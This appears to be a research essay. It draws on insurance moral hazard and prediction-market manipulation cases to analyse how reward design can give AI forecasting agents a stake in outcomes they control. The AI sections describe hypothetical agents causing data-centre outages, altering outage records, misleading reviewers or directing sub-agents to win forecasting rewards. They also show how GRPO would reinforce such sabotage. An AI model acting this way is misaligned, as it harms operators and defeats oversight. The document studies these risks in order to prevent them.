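Property owners have a reason to burn down their buildings when insurance pays more than the buildings would sell for. In 1968 Congress authorised Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans for owners in inner-city neighbourhoods that private insurers had abandoned. The plans could not reject a building for being in a dangerous neighbourhood, and in Illinois they turned down only 1% of applicants. All the property insurers in a state shared the losses, so no single company had much reason to be careful. Many plans paid the cost of rebuilding, less depreciation.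 If a plan would pay $50,000 on that basis for a worn-out building that could be sold for only $10,000, the owner stood to gain $40,000 from a fire.

*The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how FAIR plans affected housing in 26 large cities. The researchers had no records of who held FAIR policies, so they used old city directories to find neighbourhoods that had lost nearby insurance offices between 1940 and 1967, where owners were the most likely to need a FAIR plan. They measured how these neighbourhoods changed after 1968 compared with others in the same city, then compared that gap with the same gap in states that had no early FAIR plan. This removes any decline that affected both groups of states. They estimate that an affected census tract lost 313 pre-war homes because of the plans, or about 30% of its 1950 housing stock.

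Their results on fires support the same conclusion. According to the Philadelphia Fed's summary of the research, *Decay, Abandonment, and Profits*, cities in early-FAIR states had 32% more building fires after 1968 than cities without the plans. Fires fell sharply after 1980, when reforms reduced over-insurance. The plans had introduced both insurance where there had been little and payouts above market value. Because the reforms mainly changed the payouts, the fall in fires helps separate the two effects.

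The estimates don't show how many landlords set fires deliberately. Many probably stopped repairing the wiring and collected rent until a fire broke out, and derelict buildings also harm the properties around them. A federal inquiry in 1978 found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson, although 33% of FAIR fire claims in Illinois in 1977 were for arson. All these landlords had an insurable interest because they owned the buildings. The plans failed because they valued losses at more than any buyer would have paid for the buildings.

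A second study of over-insurance found the opposite. Eighteen states have "valued policy" laws, which make insurers pay the full amount written in a homeowner's policy after certain total losses by fire, even if the house was worth less. Molk's *Playing with Fire?* used 4.1 million insurance claims from 2002 to 2011 to test whether fires were more common in those states. The odds that a claim was for fire, rather than theft or vandalism, were 16% to 17% lower there. When Louisiana's supreme court unexpectedly rejected the state's law in 2008, those odds rose.

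Molk's data measure fire claims as a share of all claims, so a state with more burglaries would appear to have fewer fires. States with these laws are also concentrated in the middle of the country and may differ in ways his controls missed. The Louisiana result is harder to dismiss. Molk offers a plausible explanation for both results, which is that insurers that have to pay the full amount may take more care over how much cover they sell. FAIR insurers could not be as selective. If he is right, over-insurance is most dangerous when the party that pays has no power to refuse the cover, or no reason to. The claims data can't confirm this, because they don't record how insurers chose their customers.

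Homeowners may also misunderstand what they would be paid. Molk found that fire claims became more common when house prices fell, even though a falling price mostly reflects the land, which the policy doesn't cover. *A Burning Question* (Eriksen and Carson, 2015) studied the same link in 4.8 million American fires between 1986 and 2010. A trade newsletter item (*Study Shows Link Between Home Values and Arson*, The Real Estate, Updates, News & Tips Messenger) reports their estimate as 3.8 more fires a month per million residents after local prices fell by 10% to 15% over six months. Like Dennison, an owner who sets such a fire acts on the payment he expects, which may differ from the one he would get.

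### Careless drivers and missing cars

Most moral hazard is less extreme than arson. An insured person may take less care, for instance by leaving a car unlocked, even if the insurance would cover only part of the loss.

Quebec's car insurers offered a clause that gave owners a new car if theirs was stolen in the first two years. The clause was worth most near the end of that period, when the old car had lost the most value, and a Montreal police official described it as an invitation to have one's car replaced around the 23rd month. *Assurance valeur à neuf et vols d'automobiles* (Bujold, Dionne and Gagné, 1997) examined 130,851 policies from 1992 and found that theft claims became more likely as the clause neared its end. A real thief doesn't know what is in the owner's policy, so the change probably came from the owners. Adverse selection is a poor explanation, since owners who bought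 the clause because they feared theft would have had the same fear in the first month. But Bujold and colleagues could not tell fraud from carelessness. The two can blur together, as in their example of a driver who leaves the keys in the car hoping it will be stolen.

Ellen and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by Weisburd that each $100 of motor cover in Israel leads to 1.7% more accidents. Employers there often choose their workers' car insurance, so Weisburd could study drivers whose cover did not depend on whether they expected to crash. Drivers with more cover probably drove or parked a little less carefully, since it is unlikely that many crashed on purpose for $100.

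Molk also reviews research on workplace injuries, which found that more generous compensation had no significant effect on the number of accidents. People take less care when the payment makes up for most of what they would lose, but a workplace injury, such as the loss of a hand, takes away a great deal that money can't replace.

### Lenders who gain from a bankruptcy

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and if the named borrower defaults, the seller pays the buyer the difference between the debt's face value and its market value after the default. Unlike an insurance policyholder, the buyer doesn't usually have to own any of the debt.

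A lender can influence whether a struggling borrower goes bankrupt, because it can agree to accept less than it is owed or refuse. Suppose a company owes a lender $100. The lender gets $70 if they restructure the debt and recovers $40 if the company goes bankrupt. A credit default swap pays 60 cents per dollar of debt covered if the company goes bankrupt, but assume that a voluntary restructuring does not trigger it.

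| Debt covered by the swap | Lender's total after restructuring | Lender's total after bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $70 | $40 |
| $50 | $70 | $70 |
| $100 | $70 | $100 |
| $200 | $70 | $160 |

Without a swap, the lender prefers restructuring to bankruptcy. If a swap covers half the debt, the lender is indifferent, and if it covers all of the debt, the lender is $30 better off if the borrower goes bankrupt. The legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black called such a lender an empty creditor, because it keeps a creditor's votes without a creditor's financial stake in the borrower's survival.

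A rule that limited cover to the amount of debt held would forbid only the last row of the table. It would allow the $60 payout because the lender loses $60 relative to full repayment. But full repayment is no longer possible, and bankruptcy leaves the lender only $30 worse off than restructuring. The *Zong*'s owners had the same kind of incentive, because most of their loss had already happened and the contract paid them for it only if the worse outcome followed.

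Bolton and Oehmke (2011), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, showed that the tougher bargaining of lenders who hold credit default swaps can also do good. A borrower who could pay in full may threaten to default to get a discount. The threat fails against a lender with a swap, so lenders are willing to lend more. In the paper's model, however, lenders buy more protection than would be best for lender and borrower together, and some companies that a restructuring would have saved go bankrupt. This happens even though swap sellers foresee it and charge a fair price.

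Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014), in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, tested the prediction on about 900 North American companies on whose debt swaps began trading between 1997 and 2009. The companies' likelihood of bankruptcy more than doubled after trading began. This could be selection again, if traders start buying protection when they already see trouble coming. To address this, the researchers used how heavily a company's banks hedged their foreign-exchange risk to predict whether swaps would exist, assuming that a bank's currency hedging has no other connection with the company's failure. They also found a stronger effect where the swaps did not pay out on a restructuring, as the empty-creditor argument predicts. But they could not see which lenders held protection, and Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel (2016) found no sign that swaps pushed distressed American companies into bankruptcy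 rather than private restructuring. The evidence suggests that swap trading has some effect on credit risk but doesn't settle how much of that effect comes from lenders who want a default.

In 2018 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, openly tried to arrange a default. It had bought swaps that would pay out if the American homebuilder Hovnanian defaulted, and it offered the company cheap refinancing on condition that it skip an interest payment on bonds held by a Hovnanian subsidiary. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, but missing it would count as a default. The deal also included new bonds with a low interest rate, which would trade well below face value and so increase the payout on the swaps. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued. Hovnanian missed the payment in May, but the parties settled before the grace period ran out and the company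 paid the interest.

GSO could not miss Hovnanian's payment itself, so it paid Hovnanian to miss it. Everyone involved except the sellers of protection would have gained, and no creditor outside the group would have lost money. In 2019 the swap industry changed its standard contract so that a missed payment would normally trigger a payout only if it was connected with a real decline in the borrower's finances. Restricting who may hold a swap would not have been enough, because a large investor that really owned the bonds could have made the same offer.

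### Europe's ban on uncovered swaps

The European Union adopted something close to an insurable-interest rule for government debt. Since November 2012, investors have not been allowed to buy a credit default swap on an EU government's debt unless they hold that debt or have other assets or liabilities exposed to a fall in its value. An investor can prove that other assets or liabilities qualify by showing a correlation of at least 70% between their value and the price of the government's debt over the previous year. The size of the swap position must also be in proportion to the exposure. Market makers are exempt, and a national regulator can suspend the ban if its government's bond market stops working properly.

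This test allows a bank with many loans to Italian companies to protect itself against an Italian default without owning any Italian bonds. It is a modern version of Lawrence's approach in *Lucena*, which depended on what the holder would lose. But a correlation measured over the past year may not last until a default, so the test has the same weakness as checking for insurable interest only when a life policy begins.

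Studies of the ban have mostly measured trading. In its April 2013 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund found little evidence that uncovered swaps had raised governments' borrowing costs, and it warned that the ban could make the market less liquid. Swap trading did fall in parts of the market, but the euro crisis was easing at the same time, which would have reduced demand for protection anyway.

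None of this shows whether the ban prevented anyone from causing a default. Few holders of a swap on Italy could make it default. The politicians who wanted the ban were mainly worried that speculation would frighten lenders and raise interest rates, so that the market price would change the outcome it was supposed to predict.

### From policyholders to software agents

The human evidence is better on the effect of excessive payouts than on the insurable-interest rule itself, because none of these studies compares killings or fires in places with and without the rule. The best support for limiting the size of payouts is the fall in fires after the FAIR reforms, though Molk's results are a reason not to treat even that as settled.

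Some of the lessons don't depend on human psychology, such as the need to measure a penalty against what the agent can still lose. Suppose an operator penalises the data-centre agent for missing a monthly uptime target, to cancel the 0.60 the agent gains from an outage after forecasting one at 0.8. If the cluster misses the target on the 10th, another outage on the 20th adds no penalty, so the agent again gains the full 0.60. The agent is then in the position of the lender who has already lost the chance of full repayment.

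The rates from these markets don't carry over to AI agents. Concern for the tenants, fear of prison, or the trouble of finding someone to set the fire may stop a landlord from burning his building, and the 32% increase in fires occurred despite these deterrents. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, and one with the right access can trigger a restart as easily as it writes a log entry. Whether it has anything like a conscience depends on its training. Training an agent only on its forecasting score gives it no reason to hesitate, but one that developers have successfully trained to refuse harmful actions might be safer than the average landlord.

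An agent also has many more chances to interfere than a landlord does. If it makes 1,000 forecasts a week and interferes with one in 10,000, it will cause about five incidents a year. Few landlords own enough buildings for such a low rate to matter. When developers run many copies of the same model, the copies may also share the same fault, whereas landlords differ from one another.

Prosecution can't replace barring a contract in advance when the holder is an AI agent, because an agent can't go to prison. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) recommends the insurable-interest doctrine as a model for prediction markets because it bars the contract in advance instead of relying only on punishing the holder afterwards. The two measures work together for people, but with AI agents more depends on barring the contract.

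Refusing a reward deters harm only if the refusal influences whoever might cause the harm. Dennison's policies were void from the day the companies issued them, but that did not deter her because she expected to be paid. Similarly, if an AI agent's developers announce that a score earned by causing an outage will not count, but the training program still adds it to the total, the agent will learn from that score. The Alabama court made the insurance companies responsible for checking before they issued the policies. For an AI forecaster, the nearest equivalent to those companies is whoever writes the reward.

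## Judging which outcomes the agent can influence, and which questions to exclude

Before an AI agent makes its first forecast, whoever writes its reward can check what it can influence, just as the Alabama insurers could have checked Dennison's insurable interest before they sold her a policy. The check has to go beyond the actions the agent is meant to take, because in several recent betting cases the suspected or proven weak point was something that looked incidental, such as a thermometer or a few seconds of trading on another exchange.

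### Tracing the agent's reach

The designer can start by listing the agent's tools, its permissions, its readers, and the other agents it can instruct. For each item, the designer asks whether the agent could use it to change the event, and whether the agent could use it to change the record used to settle the question. The answers for the data-centre agent might look like this.

| What the agent has | Effect on the outage | Effect on the outage record |
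|---|---|---|
| Tools | Restart a machine at a bad moment | Block the monitoring program's traffic |
| Permissions | Change the limits on power or cooling | Change the threshold that defines an outage |
| Audiences | Persuade engineers to postpone a repair | Persuade a reviewer to reclassify an incident |
| Sub-agents | Have a scheduling agent overload the cluster | Have a reporting agent leave an incident out |

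Almost any useful agent will have some entries in such a table, so the designer also needs to know how much each route would cost the agent and how likely someone is to notice. Roughly, the agent gains by interfering when

S × Δp > c + d × F

where S is its stake, Δp is how much the interference raises the chance of the outcome that pays, c is the cost of interfering, d is the chance of detection and F is the penalty if someone catches it. After a forecast of 0.8, the data-centre agent has a stake of 0.60. Late on a quiet Saturday, a restart would raise the chance of an outage from almost 0 to almost 1 and cost the agent nothing. A penalty of 3 points would deter it only if the operator caught at least one such restart in five.

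The operator can measure the effort needed to cause an outage by telling a copy of the agent to cause one on a test cluster and counting the steps it takes. The chance of detection is harder to estimate, because operators know only about the interference they have caught. An operator with no good estimate should assume that the chance is low. The operator also needs to redo the whole list whenever the agent gets a new tool or a more capable model replaces the old one.

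### A thermometer at an airport

Polymarket, the largest prediction market, lets people bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled these bets using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle Airport, as Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*. On the evening of 6 April the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), it jumped by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each spike set that day's high.

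One trader bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would pass about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader paid about half a cent for each dollar of the payout. At 50 cents, the same bet would have made a profit of only $119. Someone who can force an outcome makes the most money from outcomes that everyone else considers very unlikely. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* puts the total winnings over the two days at about $34,000.

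The evidence of tampering is strong but circumstantial. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The French weather service, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint after examining the data and one of its instruments. The claim in headlines that someone used a hair dryer was an online rumour. French authorities were still investigating in August 2026, according to *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, by the law professors Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport but let the settled bets stand.

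McCarthy's weatherman could not change the weather, but a bet on the temperature at an airport pays out based on a sensor reading, which anyone who can reach the sensor can change. An AI agent with a password to the sensor's database could change the reading remotely. Tampering can also hurt people who never placed a bet, because the airport uses the same readings to operate safely.

### Rigged pitches and a congressman's plans

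In November 2025 US prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that bettors working with them could win wagers on the pitches' speed and result. They renewed the allegations in a further indictment in February 2026. Macey and Enriques use the case to show why some rigging is so hard to catch. A pitcher fully controls whether he throws a ball or a strike, and pitchers throw balls all the time, so one more doesn't look suspicious. The winner of a whole game is much harder to fix because dozens of people affect it. Restarts in a data centre are as ordinary as balls in baseball, so one that an agent triggered to make its forecast come true might not look suspicious either.

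In the scheme prosecutors describe, the bettors had a stake in the outcome and the pitchers influenced it. AI agents could divide the work the same way if one agent received a forecasting score and instructed another that had access to the cluster. A designer who looked only at the first agent's tools would wrongly conclude that it had no influence over the outcome.

In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, issued a consent order against George Santos, a former congressman. It found that he had used Kalshi, a US exchange, to trade on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. To move the price in his favour, he had posted misleading statements about his plans while he was trading. He agreed to give up $17,569.98, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years.

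Santos controlled the event completely, but the CFTC found that he misled other traders about his plans. It would be much harder to prove that he changed his plans for the money, because only he could know what he would otherwise have done. The trading also shows why the list of what an agent can influence should include its audiences. An agent that posts in public can move a market price without changing the event, then sell its contracts at a profit before anyone learns the outcome.

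### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

A single trader may be able to influence even an outcome that seems too large to move. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Bitcoin trades in huge volumes, but a trader who holds the contract needs to move the price only slightly, and only for a moment. If Bitcoin is a few dollars below its starting price with ten seconds left, a burst of buying may be enough to push it above that price. The trader then collects on the contract and can sell the Bitcoin afterwards, probably at a small loss.

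Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Polymarket settled the contract on an average of prices from several exchanges, and Binance's price closely follows that average. After the contract launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window grew by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the result was still close to even, when pushing the price is most likely to pay.

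The price also tended to move back within ten seconds, reversing about a quarter of its movement in the close windows and a tenth in the others. Real news should move a price for longer than that, so the reversal suggests that some traders were trading in order to move the price. But most of the movement lasted at least ten seconds, and some of the late trading was probably ordinary.

To see whether these pushes changed results, Dai and colleagues picked out the tenth of windows, about 1,600, in which the last ten seconds of trading were most lopsided compared with the rest of the window. When the late trading went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This difference doesn't prove manipulation by itself, because heavy selling for any reason makes a fall more likely. Traders who had sold the contract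 might also have been trading Bitcoin to limit their risk, but Dai and colleagues point out that these traders would have had almost no risk left to limit once the result looked nearly certain.

Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, which shows who profited. Out of about 243,000 accounts, Dai and colleagues identified 821 that made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and only broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. The researchers chose the accounts by their profits, so some may belong to traders who were just lucky.

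A later rule change provided a better test. In August, a few weeks after the press reported the study's first version, Polymarket started to settle the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The burst of trading on Binance largely disappeared. The 921 accounts picked out by the same method made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Accounts that had only been lucky would also have stopped winning, but luck can't explain why the trading on Binance changed.

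The suspicious windows fell disproportionately at night and at weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price. A designer should therefore estimate how hard it would be for the agent to influence an outcome at the easiest time it could choose. For the data-centre agent, that might be a holiday weekend when only one engineer is on call.

Changing how a question settles can sometimes remove the agent's influence while keeping the question. A longer window helped with Bitcoin. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the late imbalance grew by only about 7%, because ordinary trading had more time to move the price away from the line. But a longer window would make the outage question worse, because the agent would have more chances to cause an outage. Requiring several independent monitors to confirm an outage would protect the record, but the agent could still cause a real one by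 restarting the machines.

### Refusing the contract

Macey and Enriques would stop exchanges from offering the bets that are easiest to rig. They call a contract corruption-prone if its payoff depends on an event that someone in the market can materially influence, either personally or through people under their influence. A contract can meet this definition even if nobody has planned to cheat. The risk increases as the question gets narrower, so a contract on a team's record over a season is much safer than one on the next penalty. Contracts on whether someone will say particular words are especially vulnerable. During a call with investors, the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange once read out all the words that people were betting he would or wouldn't say.

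Macey and Enriques propose a presumption against listing contracts on a person's own acts, referees' decisions, statements or decisions that one individual controls, and results that depend on a settlement source someone could compromise. The presumption also covers events that would do grave harm and offer little forecasting value. If a contract isn't listed, nobody can use it to gain a stake in the event, and investigators don't have to work out afterwards why a pitcher threw a ball instead of a strike. Macey and Enriques think the public would lose little, because people learn little from a price on a referee's next call. Stock markets can't use the same solution, since closing them to prevent cheating would also stop companies from raising money.

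The proposal allows exceptions to its presumption against listing contracts whose outcomes a few people control. An exchange could list a contract on the winner of a reality show or a magazine's person of the year, because rigging would be easy to detect. It could also list the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, because businesses and investors need to protect themselves against rate changes. Safeguards such as independent verification, limits on bet size, or a ban on trading by the people involved could also overcome the presumption.

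Macey and Enriques compare this with the law's refusal to recognise wager policies, but the two rules differ in whom they exclude. Under the 1774 Act, a creditor could insure a debtor's life but a stranger could not. An exchange that refuses to list a contract on power cuts excludes everyone, including a shopkeeper who would lose a freezer full of food. It has to exclude everyone because it can't easily tell which traders work at the power station. The developer of an AI forecaster usually knows which agent will receive the reward, so it can give the outage question to an agent with no access to the cluster instead of the one that runs it, which is closer to what the 1774 Act did.

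Their assumption about low forecasting value also fails for some AI questions. Macey and Enriques include contracts on website outages and blackouts among those that reward sabotage, which seems right for a public exchange. But a data centre operator may need an outage forecast more than any other, and the agent running the cluster may be the best forecaster available. Dropping the question would avoid the bad incentive, but the operator could lose a very valuable forecast.

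### Punishing the conduct afterwards

Turk, Holden and Haugh would leave more contracts open and punish the people who rig them. They distinguish between knowing more than other traders and changing what happens. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, a 21-year-old spent hours outside the stadium timing rehearsals of the national anthem, and he reportedly made more than $50,000 by betting on its length. His trades would have made the price more accurate because they were based on real information. Someone who heats a thermometer, by contrast, falsifies the reading that traders are betting on.

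They think the law should severely punish rigging and trading on misused confidential information, and otherwise let well-informed people trade. They argue that existing laws against fraud and manipulation cover most of this, and that exchanges and employers can add their own rules. This approach keeps useful forecasts that a cautious exchange might refuse. It also depends less on guessing in advance which outcomes people can influence. A reviewer could easily have approved the Bitcoin contract, for example, reasoning that the market was too big to manipulate.

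But someone has to detect the rigging and identify the culprit. In Paris the trader deleted the account and kept the winnings, and four months later the police were still investigating. The penalty must also be large enough. Santos would have kept about $17,570 if he had escaped detection. He was caught, so he lost that gain and paid another $17,500. On those terms, a trader would make money on average if the chance of being caught were below one half.

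Refusing to list a question can also fail. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which American regulators do not supervise, so a stricter American listing rule would not have stopped them. But a developer has more control over its own training rewards than a regulator has over the world's betting sites. Waiting to punish interference is also riskier with an agent in training, because the agent learns from every undetected case. Refusing the reward is therefore the better default when an agent has strong influence over a harmful event, with penalties as a backup.

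### Paying insiders for what they know

The economist Robin Hanson, who came up with the idea for the Policy Analysis Market, defended letting even the people behind an attack trade on it. When a senator asked why terrorists wouldn't bet on their own plans, Hanson replied, "We're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones*, 2003). Tom Rietz, a finance professor on the board of the Iowa Electronic Market, makes a milder version of the argument in an article from the Tippie College of Business (2026). He says a market meant to gather information should welcome insiders, who have the most of it, although they can profit at the expense of people who trade to reduce their risks.

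Hanson's argument is strongest when the attack would go ahead with or without the market. The trader then reveals an existing danger, which the authorities may be able to prevent. If the attack is worthwhile only because of the payout, the market is paying for a warning about an attack it caused. An AI agent trained only on its forecasting score is in the second situation, because it has no earlier plan to reveal and the score gives it a reason to form one.

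The bribe also buys useful information only if the trade moves the price and someone notices in time. Macey and Enriques report that the price of a contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from below 2% to above 70% in the hours before the announcement, which looks like the result of a leak. But they also report a set of trades on whether Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela that made about $485,000 from $38,533, apparently without much effect on the price. Insiders have good reason to buy quietly, because pushing up the price makes any further contracts they buy more expensive.

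The accuracy of prediction markets may rarely depend on insiders. Macey and Enriques cite a study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that most of its accuracy came from about 3% of accounts, whose owners were unusually good at using public information. The study flagged only 967 of 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, and those accounts made about 0.2% of the trades by value. Excluding people who control an event would therefore probably reduce overall accuracy only slightly. It could still reduce accuracy a great deal on questions that only an insider can answer, which may include the state of a private data centre.

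### The Policy Analysis Market

The market DARPA cancelled in 2003 is useful for comparing these views, partly because its critics and its designers described it differently. According to its website, as quoted in Reason (2003), the market would offer contracts on the economic, civil and military prospects of eight Middle Eastern countries, including Israel, Iran and Turkey, and on the effects of American involvement in each. The Pentagon hoped to enrol 10,000 traders by that October.

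The critics had more specific events in mind. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of people profiting from an attack by North Korea or the assassination of Yasser Arafat. North Korea was not one of the eight countries, and Arafat did not lead any of them. But according to Macey and Enriques, one example presented to Congress was a biological attack on Israel, which was on the list. Hanson evidently thought the cancellation was a loss, and he called the project "a thwarted experiment" in the subtitle of his 2007 article *The Policy Analysis Market*.

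Almost no trader could influence Turkey's economic growth, so a contract on it would pass the influence check. A contract on a biological attack would fail, because a small group could carry one out and the harm would be enormous. Macey and Enriques would refuse that contract, but they see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. That is too generous. A government can fall because someone kills its leader, so a contract on a broad question may still pay an assassin unless its terms exclude that route. The designer has to check every way the event could come about, including those not mentioned in the contract.

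Punishment afterwards offers little protection here. Someone willing to commit mass murder has already accepted a risk far worse than a fine for market manipulation, and by then the victims are dead. Hanson's bribe might have brought a warning, but an analyst watching the price would probably have missed it, because Shah and Steinhardt estimated that such a bet could win only about $300. DARPA cancelled the whole project, but it could have refused only the contracts on attacks and assassinations. That would have removed the worst incentives, and the contracts on growth or trade would still have produced useful forecasts.

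### Five questions for an AI forecaster

The same considerations can help sort questions for an AI agent. How a question should be treated depends on the agent's access as well as the subject, so the table lists the conditions that would change the treatment.

| Question | Agent's influence | Harm from interference | Value of the forecast | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where will a hurricane make landfall? | None over the storm | Serious if it alters weather data | High | Score normally if it can't alter the data |
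| Will a system the agent runs have an outage? | Almost complete | High | High | Keep the question, but don't pay this agent for accuracy |
| Will a politician say a certain word in a speech? | None, or complete if it drafts the speech | Low | Low | Drop the question if it has any part in the speech |
| Will a central bank cut interest rates? | Usually very small | High | High | Score normally unless it advises the bank |
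| Will someone attack a company's computers? | Large if it can run code on outside networks | Severe | High | Never pay an agent with that access for accuracy |

Macey and Enriques use a hurricane's path as an example of an event nobody controls, and they accept contracts on interest-rate decisions because they help manage risk. Accepting questions about rate decisions needs more care when the forecaster is an AI agent. A committee of twelve makes the Federal Reserve's decisions, and an agent that only reads the news has almost no chance of swaying it. An agent that writes the committee's briefings might have more influence than any single member, because all of them would read its work.

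The cyberattack question needs a stricter rule than the outage question because a capable agent with internet access might be able to choose from thousands of targets, not just a cluster it runs. The "someone" in the question also includes the agent itself. Naming a single company would narrow the choice of targets but wouldn't remove the incentive to attack. Security teams could still use forecasts from an agent that only reads reports, as long as it can't pass instructions to another agent that has network access.

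The insurable-interest rule is of limited use for the politician's speech because it assumes that the event is bad, and there is nothing bad about a politician saying "inflation" or leaving the word out. Read literally, the 1774 Act would void the bet on either side, as Mansfield did with the bet on d'Eon's sex, but it offers no way to choose a safer stake. Rate cuts raise a similar difficulty, since they help borrowers and hurt savers. An agent that drafts the speech can still make its forecast worthless by putting the word in, so the designer has to exclude the agent because of its influence alone.

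## Rewarding a forecaster without giving it a stake in the outcome

An operator may still want outage forecasts from an agent it can't safely reward for accuracy. Several methods other than rewarding the agent on live outcomes can teach it to forecast without giving it anything to gain from an outage.

### Training on questions already resolved

The simplest method is to train on events that are already over. *FutureWorld* describes two projects that did this with a Brier score as the reward. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions. Both models became better forecasters.

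The model still has a stake in each outcome, but it can't gain by interfering because no action can change last year's result. An operator could train an outage forecaster the same way on old logs, by giving it the readings up to each Monday and scoring its forecast for the following week.

The developers have to keep the answers away from the model, because an agent with a search engine could look up who won last year's election. Both projects limited this problem by collecting the background material before training began, but their models then got no practice at deciding what to look for. Archives also become outdated. After an operator replaces the cooling system, for example, logs from before the change may be a poor guide to the next failure.

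### Waiting a day for the answer

*FutureWorld* trains models on questions that nobody can answer yet. Its software gathers upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. After removing unsuitable ones, it has about 2,047 a day, from which it picks 500 that cover a range of subjects. At 20:00 each evening it collects the day's questions, and the model makes four separate attempts at each one. In each attempt, the model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The software stores the attempts, and at 20:30 the next evening it looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. It drops the questions it can't find an answer to in time, which on average are about 36% of the total.

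The researchers trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved. In a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three models did better than before training, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search. So a model can learn something from live outcomes in about a week. It is still unclear whether models learn more from live outcomes than from archived ones, because the researchers did not compare their models with versions trained on old questions.

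One of *FutureWorld*'s example questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. Questions of this kind led to the suspected sensor tampering in Paris. This one is safe to use here because the model can only search, so it can't reach a thermometer, post a rumour or instruct another agent, and because nobody acts on its forecasts.

The same training loop would be dangerous if the model could act. *FutureWorld* uses GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at one question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts at the outage question run at once. Three report a probability of 0.2 and leave the cluster alone, while the fourth reports 1 and restarts the cluster at a bad moment.

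| Outcome | Score for each report of 0.2 | Score for the report of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No outage | 0.96 | 0 |
| Outage | 0.36 | 1 |

The fourth attempt would probably have got the lowest possible score without the restart. Instead it scores 1 against a group average of 0.52, so training makes both the forecast and the restart more likely. The other three attempts lose points for a forecast that was reasonable when they made it. Waiting a day for the outcome doesn't help, because the agent can act during that day. An agent with access to the website that publishes the result could also avoid a bad score by delaying publication, because the software drops questions whose answers arrive late.

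### Grading the reasoning

A developer can also leave the outcome out of the reward. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way. A second model graded each stage of the forecaster's research on how well it searched, weighed the evidence, reasoned, set its probability and kept its notes. A stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, scored −1 whatever its other merits. The grader was never given the outcome, so the forecaster had no stake in it.

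Their reasons were mostly practical. Some questions take months to resolve, and a reward based on the outcome can favour a lucky guess. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions, and those with reasoning errors were right about as often as the others. This supports their complaint that outcomes are a noisy guide to reasoning, but it could also mean that some of the errors they looked for don't matter much to a forecast.

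The results are good all the same. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Model | 126 Polymarket questions | 229 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| After training on examples with a note-keeping tool | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After further training on the grades | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came before the model received any grades, while nearly all of the improvement on ForecastBench came afterwards. A version trained on the same grades with GRPO improved much less, scoring 0.160 and 0.176, so the training method mattered as well as the reward.

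The agent can still gain by impressing the grader, perhaps with research that looks more thorough than it is. For an outage forecaster, this is much less dangerous than an incentive to bring down a cluster. But the operator has to rely on the grader's idea of good reasoning, which could be wrong in ways that only outcomes would reveal.

### A predictor with no stake at all

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. They want no part of the design to give it a reason to make the world more predictable, so they would train it on a fixed set of data, with an objective that nothing outside the computer can affect.

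*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the idea with a "disinterested" predictor, one "given no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about". It uses consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a model's deployed outputs never feed back into its reward or selection. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. For example, it could estimate the chance of an outage if engineers read its forecast and the chance if they don't, but whether the outage happened would not affect its reward.

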